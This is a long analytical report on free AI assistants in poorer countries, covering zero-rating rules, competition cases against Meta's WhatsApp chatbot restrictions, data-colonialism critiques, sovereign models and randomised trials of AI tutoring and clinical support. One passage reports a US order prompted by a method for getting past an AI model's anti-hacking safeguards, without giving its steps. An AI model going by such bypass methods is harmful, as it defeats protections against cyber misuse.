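The rule also excludes text messages, because it covers only data sent over the internet. Africell's specially priced SMS chatbot would be legal under a rule that copied India's wording. Oddly, people with basic phones, who have the fewest alternatives, would get the least protection from a gatekeeper.

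Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, so an offer that zero-rates everything in WhatsApp also zero-rates Meta AI. Hoskins cites a survey of 100 countries, in all of which carriers zero-rated at least one Facebook-owned app. Meta may therefore have the most widely zero-rated assistant in the world without having negotiated any deals for it. India's rule would stop a carrier from zero-rating WhatsApp, but it gives TRAI no power over which assistants Meta allows in the app.

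### Where the comparison with Free Basics breaks down

Anyone could open Free Basics and read the list of services. A critic could count the American ones, notice that a local newspaper was missing and ask Facebook to add it. An AI assistant has no such list, because it writes a new answer each time, and the wording may change with the user's language, earlier conversations or the model behind the app. To find out whether Gemini treats a religious minority fairly, a regulator has to ask it many questions, repeatedly, and judge the replies. Facebook could also open Free Basics to outside developers, but they have no equivalent way to apply for inclusion in an assistant's answers.

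Free Basics users could read only what was on the listed sites, while a free assistant will discuss irrigation, divorce law or the failings of the government, though it will refuse some questions. TRAI's fear that newcomers would see only a narrow range of information therefore applies less to assistants, at least in terms of topics.

The net neutrality case is stronger if one counts authors. Even a small set of websites includes several publishers who may disagree with each other, whereas everything an assistant writes comes from one company's model. If Gemini is free but the pages it links to are not, a user with no data left can read the summary but may be unable to open the source and check it. This is the closest parallel to the old walled garden. A regulator could partly address it by requiring any carrier that zero-rates an assistant to zero-rate the pages it cites, though this would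 help only the users who open them.

### Bundles and below-cost prices under competition law

Competition law covers AI companies as well as carriers, so it can apply where a data tariff rule does not. But it is harder to use, because a complainant usually has to show that a company has market power and has used it to keep rivals out.

India's Competition Act forbids a dominant company from selling below cost to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. A free chatbot is priced below cost because every answer takes some computing, but that alone isn't an offence. When Airtel complained that Jio's free launch offers broke this rule, the Competition Commission of India dismissed the complaint in 2017 because Jio, then a newcomer, was not dominant. The same reasoning would protect Perplexity today. OpenAI is more exposed because ChatGPT has far more daily users in India than its rivals, but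 even a large share may not count as dominance in a young market that Google is also spending heavily to enter.

Google could face a different complaint, because the Act also bars a company from using a dominant position in one market to enter or protect another. The Commission found in 2022 that Google had abused its dominance in markets connected with Android phones, but a complainant would still need to show that this dominance contributed to Gemini's success.

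Google and OpenAI seem unlikely to follow the usual pattern of predatory pricing, in which a company drives out its rivals and then raises its price. Both can afford to give subscriptions away for years, and each has good reason to keep the other from charging much. Indian start-ups are in a worse position, and may fail even if no large company meant to drive them out. A small company that builds a good Marathi assistant has to recover its costs, so it must persuade people to pay ₹200 or ₹300 a month when they already have a more famous product for free.

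Bundling makes that harder. Jio chose one assistant for everyone on its qualifying plans and didn't offer customers the money instead. Google also has a financial tie to Jio, having agreed in 2020 to buy 7.7% of its parent company. This resembles the conflict of interest that worried TRAI, where a carrier has a stake in one of the services competing for its customers. (Facebook bought nearly 10% of the same company that year, so Jio had more than one friend to choose from.)

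There is a decent case that Jio's Gemini offer does not lock up the market. Customers could still install any assistant they liked, and the offer seems to have won Gemini few new daily users in its first weeks. A more serious effect might appear once customers have built up months of chat history, but a regulator would need evidence of it. A carrier could avoid most of the objection by giving customers a voucher to spend on any of several assistants.

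### WhatsApp and the rival chatbots

The most advanced cases on access to AI assistants concern a messaging app rather than a carrier. In October 2025 WhatsApp announced new terms for businesses that would shut out AI companies whose main product was a chatbot, starting on 15 January 2026. According to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move*, the terms would have removed ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and smaller services, but not Meta AI. PPC Land also reports that 99% of Brazilian smartphone owners have WhatsApp, so a chatbot's absence from it inconveniences many people.

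On 21 November 2025, two of the smaller services, Luzia from Spain and Zapia from Colombia, took the matter to Brazil's competition authority, CADE (2026). CADE's investigators suspended the new terms in January while they looked into them. Meta fought the suspension in court and briefly had it lifted, but a federal judge in Brasília then ruled for CADE. In a decision quoted by CADE, the judge found that banning rivals would give Meta AI an "artificial monopoly" inside WhatsApp.

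Meta's main arguments before CADE's tribunal were that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems and that AI companies did not need WhatsApp to compete. CADE unanimously rejected the appeal on 4 March 2026, finding that a total ban was out of proportion to any overload problem. The second argument has some merit for OpenAI, since tens of millions of people open the ChatGPT app every day. It is much less convincing for a small company, or for customers whose phone plans include little besides WhatsApp.

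Meta then let the chatbots in but charged them for each message. In April, CADE ruled that the fee also broke its order and kept in place a fine of R$250,000 (roughly $50,000) a day until Meta complied. Meta said that its fee was reasonable and that the order had never required free access. The commissioner in charge of the case, Carlos Jacques, compared the fee to a "constructive refusal to deal", which means setting terms so expensive that they work like a refusal. *Analysis of the WhatsApp case before CADE* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Baptista, treats this as an old theory adapted to digital markets. The theory could also be adapted to carriers that charge outsiders far above cost for bulk texts while selling a cheap SMS chatbot of their own, since this is quite similar.

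All of these Brazilian rulings are interim. They preserve the earlier conditions while CADE investigates whether Meta broke competition law. Brazil's Congress may legislate before CADE decides. *PL das big techs* (Magalhães, 2026) reports that the lower house has approved a bill with rules for monitoring the economic conduct of large technology companies, but the Senate still has to vote on it.

Events in Europe have followed nearly the same course. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Meta replaced its ban with paid access in March 2026, as Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* recounts. The Commission also objected to the fee, which it considered unsustainable for rivals, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). It then told Meta to restore free access until the investigation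 ends, as it announced on 9 June in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order can last until June 2029, but Teresa Ribera (2026), the competition commissioner, hopes to decide the case before then.

This is only the second such order that the Commission has made under current EU competition law, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm acting for Meta. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, but a judge can, and Steptoe notes that a court suspended an earlier one against the data company IMS Health in 2001. The Commission has since published its full reasoning. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's claims about technical strain, as well as its arguments that rivals don't need WhatsApp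 and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Both disputes are about access for rivals. Italy's competition authority is also investigating how Meta added its own assistant to WhatsApp. Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals* describes the concern that Meta, by pre-installing Meta AI, pushed it on people who only wanted a messaging app. This concern comes closest to the complaint against a carrier bundle, because a rival with full access to WhatsApp can still lose users to the assistant already built into it.

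The orders protect chatbots in Brazil and the European Union, but not TheTeacher.AI, which also reached its users through WhatsApp and whose main function is to answer questions with a model. If Meta applied its October 2025 terms to a service like that in Sierra Leone, teachers could lose an assistant designed for their schools and find Meta AI in its place. Their government would have to bring its own case against a company whose yearly revenue is many times the country's GDP.

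## The case for local control of data and models

A regulator can force Meta to allow rival chatbots on WhatsApp, but most of those rivals also belong to foreign companies, run on foreign computers and are subject to a foreign government. Some critics think this foreign control is the deeper problem with free assistants, and that no price cut or competition ruling will fix it. They want poorer countries to control more of the data, models and computers.

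Many of these critics describe the problem as a new form of empire. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists five recent books on technology with "empire" or "empires" in the title, and notes that the best-known academic article on "data colonialism" has over 2,000 citations. The main arguments are older than ChatGPT and were about social media, loan apps and school software, so they need some adapting to fit AI assistants.

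### What the critics say companies take

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias wrote that article. Their thesis is that companies continuously extract economic value from human life by turning it into data (Couldry and Mejias, 2022). Colonial powers treated land as free for the taking, and companies now treat the record of people's daily lives the same way. In their account, both Chinese and American companies do this, and people in rich countries lose out too.

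Kwet (2019) argues in *Digital colonialism*, a case study of South Africa, that American companies dominate software, hardware and network connections there, and use that position to charge rent and watch users. Kwet's later essay, also called *Digital colonialism*, describes a loop in which the company with the most data builds the best AI service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Poorer countries provide data and then depend on the AI services built from it, much as colonies once exported cotton and imported cloth.

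The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that companies also take the authority to decide what counts as a problem and what would solve it. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) gives the example of breast cancer. In sub-Saharan Africa, patients tend to be younger, often arrive with advanced disease and have few treatments available, so examination by hand serves them better than the mammograms that work well in rich countries. An assistant that learned medicine mostly from American websites might recommend the mammogram. Birhane criticizes the business model of the large technology companies. She does not reject AI, or even Western AI, and praises a Kenyan team's model that spots disease in cassava plants.

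The companies can answer that their users agreed to the terms. In their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias compare those terms to the Requerimiento. Before taking people's land, Spanish conquerors read them this declaration in Spanish, which they could not understand. Kwet argues that people who depend on a free device from a government or company cannot choose its software. Jio customers are in a milder version of that position, since Jio picked Gemini.

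Individual consent also can't settle a question about a group. If a hundred thousand Hausa speakers let a company train on their chats, the resulting model will affect tens of millions of other Hausa speakers whom nobody asked.

The comparison with colonialism is still strained in places. A farmer who loses land can no longer farm it, but a student still has her chat after OpenAI copies it, and she probably got some help with her homework. No one forced her to open the app, either. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing colonialism's economic effects, not its violence. That is fair, but the word "colonialism" then suggests more than they are claiming.

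The data claim is also weaker for the poorest countries. The average teacher in the Sierra Leone study sent about a hundred queries a year, which are unlikely to make any company much money. Kwet's loop is more plausible in India, where tens of millions of people use ChatGPT every day.

### Data and suppliers are separate problems

A country can solve either problem without solving the other. India could require OpenAI to store Indian chats in Mumbai, but OpenAI could still switch ChatGPT off. A health ministry could instead download a Chinese model and run it on its own server. Patients' questions would then stay in the building, and nobody in China could turn the model off.

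An Indian company could collect as much data as Google does, and under Couldry and Mejias's theory that would be no improvement. Their argument therefore supports limiting what any company may collect, which is a different policy from paying for a national model.

Kwet comes closer to arguing for local models because he cares who runs the software. He favours free software, which users may study, change and share. But he points out that users lose those freedoms with cloud services, because the program runs on the company's computers. This applies to ChatGPT and Gemini, which are cloud services.

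Birhane worries that imported software also stunts local products. She cites a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of its software and that local firms mostly make add-ons. The figure comes from an advocacy group's web page, and it doesn't show that imports held local firms back. A country with a small software industry would import most of its software anyway. There is better evidence that foreign suppliers can be unreliable, because some have stopped supplying their products.

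### When a foreign supplier stops

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of it, according to the trade-law publication WorldECR (2025). Within ten days, Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, including Outlook email and Teams. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that it could not access its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

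Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law justified the suspension. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary email. Nayara also went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Rediff (2025), which also runs a news site, reports that Microsoft restored all services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing. The judge closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

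So a decision in Brussels led an American company to cut off a large Indian business, and Nayara's legal ownership of its data did not help while Microsoft controlled access to it. But the damage appears to have been limited. Nayara did scale back its refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Microsoft kept serving the rest of India. An Indian court may also have ended the cutoff in two days, though Microsoft did not explain why it restored service.

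A much wider interruption followed on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

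Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It replied that the method had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic said Fable would return worldwide the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The plan OpenAI gave away in India now relies partly on that family of models.

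Good relations with the United States did not protect countries. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

But Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, as did ChatGPT and Gemini, so a student could still get help with chemistry. How much a cut-off matters depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap ones. The premium is close to zero for explaining fractions but may be large for defending a bank against hackers. Winter-Levy expects the United States to restrict the best models more aggressively if progress is fast and the premium grows. That would hurt governments and software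 companies well before it hurt most users of a free assistant.

Some countries have had no access to lose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it left Iran off its list of supported countries.

### India's public models

Indian politicians and companies reacted to the June order at once. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said there was "simply no alternative" to building sovereign AI, meaning AI that India itself controls (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion (more than $5 billion) a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models. The government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI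 Infra Development*.

Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026) reports that warning from the chief executive of Sarvam, an Indian company that builds models. He has an obvious interest in making the distinction, but he is right about it.

In 2024 the Indian government committed about ₹104 billion over five years to the IndiaAI Mission. The best-known company the mission supports is Sarvam, to which it lent 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips with a subsidy of about ₹990 million ($11 million). In February 2026 Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which it had trained from scratch to handle 22 Indian languages. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is building another family of models with close to ₹10 billion from the mission.

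### Adapting someone else's model

Most countries can't afford to train a model from scratch, but they can start with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A local team can train it further on text in its own languages, then have local people give the human feedback that OpenAI or Google would otherwise control. The adapted model will still carry assumptions from the original, whose training data the local team usually can't inspect.

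The team can then run the model on its own machines. Each parameter normally takes up two bytes, or half a byte if the team compresses the model, which reduces its quality somewhat. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory, or 35 when compressed, so only the compressed version fits on a single H100 chip, which has 80. A model with 8 billion parameters compresses to 4 gigabytes and fits on a decent laptop, which makes it a realistic option for a district hospital with a poor internet connection.

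Singapore funds the most established project of this kind, SEA-LION, which covers about a dozen South-East Asian languages and grew out of a S$70 million national programme. AI Singapore, the organisation that runs the project, trained the first versions itself but built later ones on models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. In November 2025 the Alibaba-based version came first among open models under 200 billion parameters on a test of South-East Asian languages. AI Singapore also runs that test, so the result deserves some caution. In 2025 Sarvam also adapted a foreign model, the French Mistral Small, and reported an average gain of about 20% on Indian-language tests.

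Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026 with partners across Latin America, had a budget of only about $550,000. It adapts Meta's Llama to Spanish and Portuguese, with indigenous languages to follow. The budget was probably too small to produce a rival to ChatGPT, and its makers present the model as a base for others to build on.

African work is more scattered. Masakhane, a network of researchers that began with volunteers, makes open datasets and tools for African languages. Google's charitable arm gave Masakhane's languages hub $3 million in 2025 for work on more than 40 languages, so one of the main alternatives to Google depends partly on Google's money. Awarri, a Nigerian company, adapted Llama for the Nigerian government to cover Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English.

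Both Awarri and Masakhane's hub belong to the alliance that GSMA (2025) announced in Kigali on 21 October 2025, with carriers including Airtel, MTN, Orange and Vodacom. The partners want to build language models "in Africa, by Africa, for Africa", and have set up working groups on data, computing, talent and policy. They cited a GSMA-led study that found such models technically feasible and economically viable. The announcement gave no budget, list of languages or release date, so for now the alliance is only a plan. It is also less African than its slogan suggests, since Orange is French, Airtel's African business has an Indian parent, and Kwet notes that Vodacom belongs mostly to Britain's Vodafone.

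| Project | Languages | Funding | Foreign parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 22 Indian languages | About ₹990 million in computing subsidy | Nvidia chips |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | About a dozen South-East Asian languages | S$70 million for the wider programme | Alibaba, Google or Meta base model; chips |
| Latam-GPT (Chile and partners) | Spanish and Portuguese | About $550,000 | Meta base model; chips |
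| Awarri's model (Nigeria) | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Nigerian English | No clear public figure | Meta base model; chips |
| African carriers' alliance | None named at launch | None announced at launch | Not yet decided |

### Cassava's exchange

Cassava Technologies, Google's partner for data-free Gemini, is trying a cheaper approach. In the same week as the Gemini deal, it announced an exchange that lets African carriers reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over a single connection. TechCabal's *Cassava’s AI exchange connects African telcos to OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic* reports that Cassava will host the exchange in regional data centres so that data stays in Africa. The exchange was in a pilot phase at launch, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cassava launches Africa’s first telecom AI exchange linking OpenAI, Google and Anthropic* (2025).

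If it works as described, a carrier could change models when one supplier raised its price or went offline, which is an improvement on a deal with one company. But the carrier chooses the model, and its customers may never know which one they are using.

The exchange would also have been little use against a broader version of the June order. All three named suppliers are American, and the order applied to people by nationality, so a data centre in Johannesburg would have made no difference. Cassava could fix this by adding a few open-weight models that run on its own machines.

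### What independence costs

The proposed Indian fund would spend ₹500 billion a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. At list price, that would buy a year of ChatGPT Go for about 104 million people. Unlike subscriptions, which leave nothing behind when they expire, the fund could leave India with trained engineers and working models. Still, a government that pays for a national model should be able to explain why the money is better spent on that than on teachers or cheaper phones.

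Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argues that India should not try to match the best models, because it lacks the computing power and the kind of chip industry it would need. He would instead use the Indian market as leverage, since it is too large for any AI company to ignore. The Nayara case gives his argument some support, but the June order does not, because Anthropic wanted to keep serving its Indian customers and the US government forbade it. Leverage over the company is useful only if it also works on the US government, and Malawi has little leverage over either.

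Building a model at home also does not end reliance on foreign technology. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) says India still gets computing power, software frameworks and platforms from abroad. Nvidia is an investor in Cassava's planned "AI factory", a large computing centre. This reliance is a strong objection to the word "sovereign", but losing access to new chips does harm more slowly than losing access to a hosted model. If the United States banned chip sales to India, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep running for years, whereas Fable stopped the same day.

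Much the same is true of open-weight models. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both China and the United States as tightening control over advanced models. Either government could stop its companies from publishing the next version, but it could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

If a government blocked foreign assistants to protect a worse local one, richer people would find a way around the block and poorer people would be left with the weaker answers. A ministry can avoid this by offering the local model alongside ChatGPT, or by using it only where it performs better. A country can also keep some control without building a model. The developers of TheTeacher.AI, for example, could have kept their own instructions and sent teachers' questions to another company's model. For a small country, controlling the instructions and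 the choice of model may be worth more than having its own model, and it costs very little.

The hardest objection to local control is that the national government may act against users' interests. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a ministry that ran a country's only free assistant could quietly train it to praise the president. Several of the critics' own examples involve governments. Kwet describes a Microsoft proposal to South Africa's education department to collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into adulthood, so that officials could study how education affects employment. Birhane warns that Kenya's national biometric ID could shut out minorities who have long struggled to get the birth certificates and ID cards needed to enrol. A farmer asking about a land dispute with local officials might reasonably prefer that the record be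 stored in California.

National models also tend to follow official languages. Sarvam's 22 languages match the number listed in India's constitution, but the 2011 census counted another 99 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each. Bhili alone had more than ten million speakers, most of them from poor tribal communities. Global companies have neglected Bhili too, so an Indian model is no worse in this respect. But if its makers publish the weights, a university or charity can train it on Bhili without asking permission, which nobody outside Google can do with Gemini.

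## What trials show about learning, health care and earnings

Local control, fair competition and cheap access matter only if assistants help the people who use them. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign assistants to some people at random and then compare them with those who didn't get one. Since random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, a later difference probably comes from the assistant or from whatever else was provided with it, which was quite a lot in most of the trials in poorer countries.

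### Lessons with a chatbot in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana

The World Bank ran its trial in Benin City, in Edo State, Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, offered an after-school English programme to first-year senior secondary pupils, aged about 15, at nine public schools with computer labs. About half were interested, and a lottery gave 657 of them a place and left 671 with only their ordinary lessons. In June and July 2024, the pupils with places could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free assistant that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each session began with a prepared prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor and not just hand over answers. Teachers with three days' training walked around and kept pupils on task.

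After six weeks, the winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the losers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.37. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered much more than the programme had. The second result is reassuring because a test written for a programme tends to overstate its effect.

The main weakness is that about 36% of the winners and half of the losers never took the final test. To see how far this could have skewed the result, De Simone and colleagues dropped the best or worst scorers from the group with the higher completion rate until the two rates matched. The English effect stayed between 0.20 and 0.24. But the gain in the schools' own exam fell to 0.13 when they reweighted the results to allow for missing pupils. A single school also supplied about a third of the sample. Without it,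 the gain on the whole test, which included questions on computers and AI, drops from 0.31 to 0.16 and is hard to distinguish from zero.

The trial also can't separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of up to 18 extra hours of English. Students who weren't selected got no extra lessons, so a teacher using worksheets might have achieved part of the same gain. The researchers doubt that extra teacher time explains the result, because human tutoring in large groups usually has small effects, but they suggest testing this directly.

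A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids that problem because the assistant replaced ordinary lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 junior secondary mathematics classes in Port Loko District. Half of the classes were chosen by lottery to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks in late 2025, while the rest carried on as before. Teachers in both groups received the same training, and an outside firm wrote the tests. Pupils shared devices in pairs and used Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini app that leads them through a problem with questions.

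The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp built by the school network Rising Academies. Rori has more than 500 short lessons and gives a struggling pupil a hint before showing a worked solution. Five of the network's schools gave pupils phones and two half-hour sessions with Rori each week, while six continued as usual. Between February and August 2023, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points in the Rori schools and 2.1 in the others.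 That difference is an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the largest of the three.

It is also the least certain, because the researchers drew lots among 11 schools but analysed 477 pupils as if each had been drawn separately. Pupils in one school share teachers and timetables, so they tend to rise or fall together. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

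where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in progress that lies between schools. With 43 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.1, which is a guess but a reasonable one, the variance is about five times as large. The confidence interval for the three-point difference then runs from roughly zero to six points. About 30% of pupils in the Rori schools also missed the second test, compared with 20% in the other schools, and those who missed it had started with lower scores.

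Better evidence on Rori may come from a planned trial in 45 Ghanaian schools with about 8,100 pupils, described in J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*.

### How much is 0.24 standard deviations?

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. If an exam has an average mark of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of pupils score between 35 and 65, and a gain of 0.24 standard deviations is 3.6 marks. That gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to just above the 59th. This is a good result for a school programme, since the median effect in trials from low- and middle-income countries is about 0.10 standard deviations, but a teacher might not notice the change in any one pupil.

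De Simone and colleagues also describe the English gain as 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. They divided the effect by the amount that pupils typically learn in a year, which their figures imply is about 0.16 standard deviations. This method converts the same gain into more years of schooling where pupils normally learn less. In a school system where pupils learned 0.40 standard deviations a year, the same 3.6 marks would count as a little over seven months.

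The conversion also combines different tests. The yearly figure comes from broad measures of what children learn, while the gain comes from a test built around six weeks of lessons. Students in Benin City did not cover a year and a half of the syllabus in those weeks. The conversion is inconsistent across trials too. Nigeria's gain of 0.31 on the whole test becomes two years, Sierra Leone's 0.26 becomes 1.2 to 1.7 years, and Ghana's 0.36, the biggest gain, becomes about one year.

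Projections over time deserve even more caution. The Nigerian researchers estimate that a full school year of the programme could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, if every session added as much as the last. A six-week trial cannot support the upper estimate, which implies that the average participant would outscore about 98% of pupils outside the programme.

### When help with practice lowers exam scores

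In all three programmes, the tool or its instructions discouraged simply giving answers. An experiment in Turkey suggests that this matters a great deal. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand high-school students over four mathematics sessions. Some practised without AI, some used a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints designed by teachers. Afterwards, everyone took a test without help.

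KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on the test. These are relative changes, so if the students without AI averaged 50 marks, the chatbot group averaged about 41. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems. Its safeguards largely removed the loss on the test, but their scores did not rise comparably when they took the test without the tutor.

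A student learns a method by trying to remember it, getting stuck and working out what went wrong. If a chatbot supplies the solution, the student finishes the exercise without doing any of that. The correct answers may then mislead both student and teacher about how much the student knows. A tutor that offers only hints leaves the student some work to do, which probably explains why it did less harm. But a hint can still help a student solve a problem they couldn't solve alone, so practice scores are a poor guide to learning even when students use a tutor.

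Plain chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could use only ordinary websites and readings. The AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, with no AI allowed, it still led by 0.21 standard deviations, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

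How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. Most asked it to explain things, and they largely kept their lead on the tests. About 9% of users had it do the work for them. Graders rated their essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage had gone a week later, when they wrote without help. This group was probably only six or seven people, and they chose how to use the tool, so the comparison is weak on its own. Other experiments that Contractor and Reyes review also suggest that how learners use AI matters. Six steered randomly chosen learners towards tutoring, and four of these raised later scores. One of the four tested the Turkish tutor, whose users scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those given the plain chatbot. A study of Chinese secondary pupils found that the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI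 users who spent as long on homework as other pupils got equally good exam results.

The Middlebury students had good reasons to use ChatGPT sensibly. They were strong students at a selective college, they worked in a supervised room, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a cash draw. Everyone in the trial also had the same fixed amount of time. A 16-year-old at home can stop studying early when ChatGPT saves her time, and nobody will test her until the end of term. The Turkish result may therefore better predict how a free chatbot affects teenagers, though a motivated one could well do better.

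Users are also poor judges of how much they are learning. Middlebury students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 percentage points, but the measured effect was 4 points. If users of a free subscription said in a survey that it helps them study, that would be very weak evidence that it does.

Studies of working adults have found mixed effects on skill. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which programmers who learned new software with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another, adults with less education kept some of their improvement once they no longer had the AI. After using a drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers wrote better even without it, but junior ones did not. Reliance may be most dangerous for people who have not yet learned to do the job themselves, who also have the most to gain from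 good teaching.

### Better notes, similar patients in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training plus an internship, see most of the patients. The clinics' record system includes AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o along with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one. An officer must read a red warning before continuing but may ignore the advice.

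The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool in 15 clinics. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But when the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Staff from Penda and OpenAI wrote the study.

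*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the randomised trial that followed, which measured patient outcomes. The researchers gave 52 clinical officers the tool and left 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

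After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, so the raw figures partly reflect differences between clinics. The effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

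The officers' notes did improve, and experts were more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. One reason this didn't clearly help patients is that only about one treatment in fifty failed anyway, which left little room for improvement. Another is that officers often disregarded good advice. In 1,000 cases with red warnings, experts judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the officers' decision was unjustified in 72% of cases.

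The average could also hide rare cases where the tool made a big difference. In a Michigan Public (2026) story, a clinician named Njeri says she would have missed a child's condition without it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One story can't show how often this happens, and Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

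The model costs four cents per patient, so the tool may be worth using even if the benefit is small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, although neither figure includes the cost of building and running the system. Penda's clinics already had high standards. A rural public clinic might have more mistakes to catch, but it might lack the electronic records the tool depends on.

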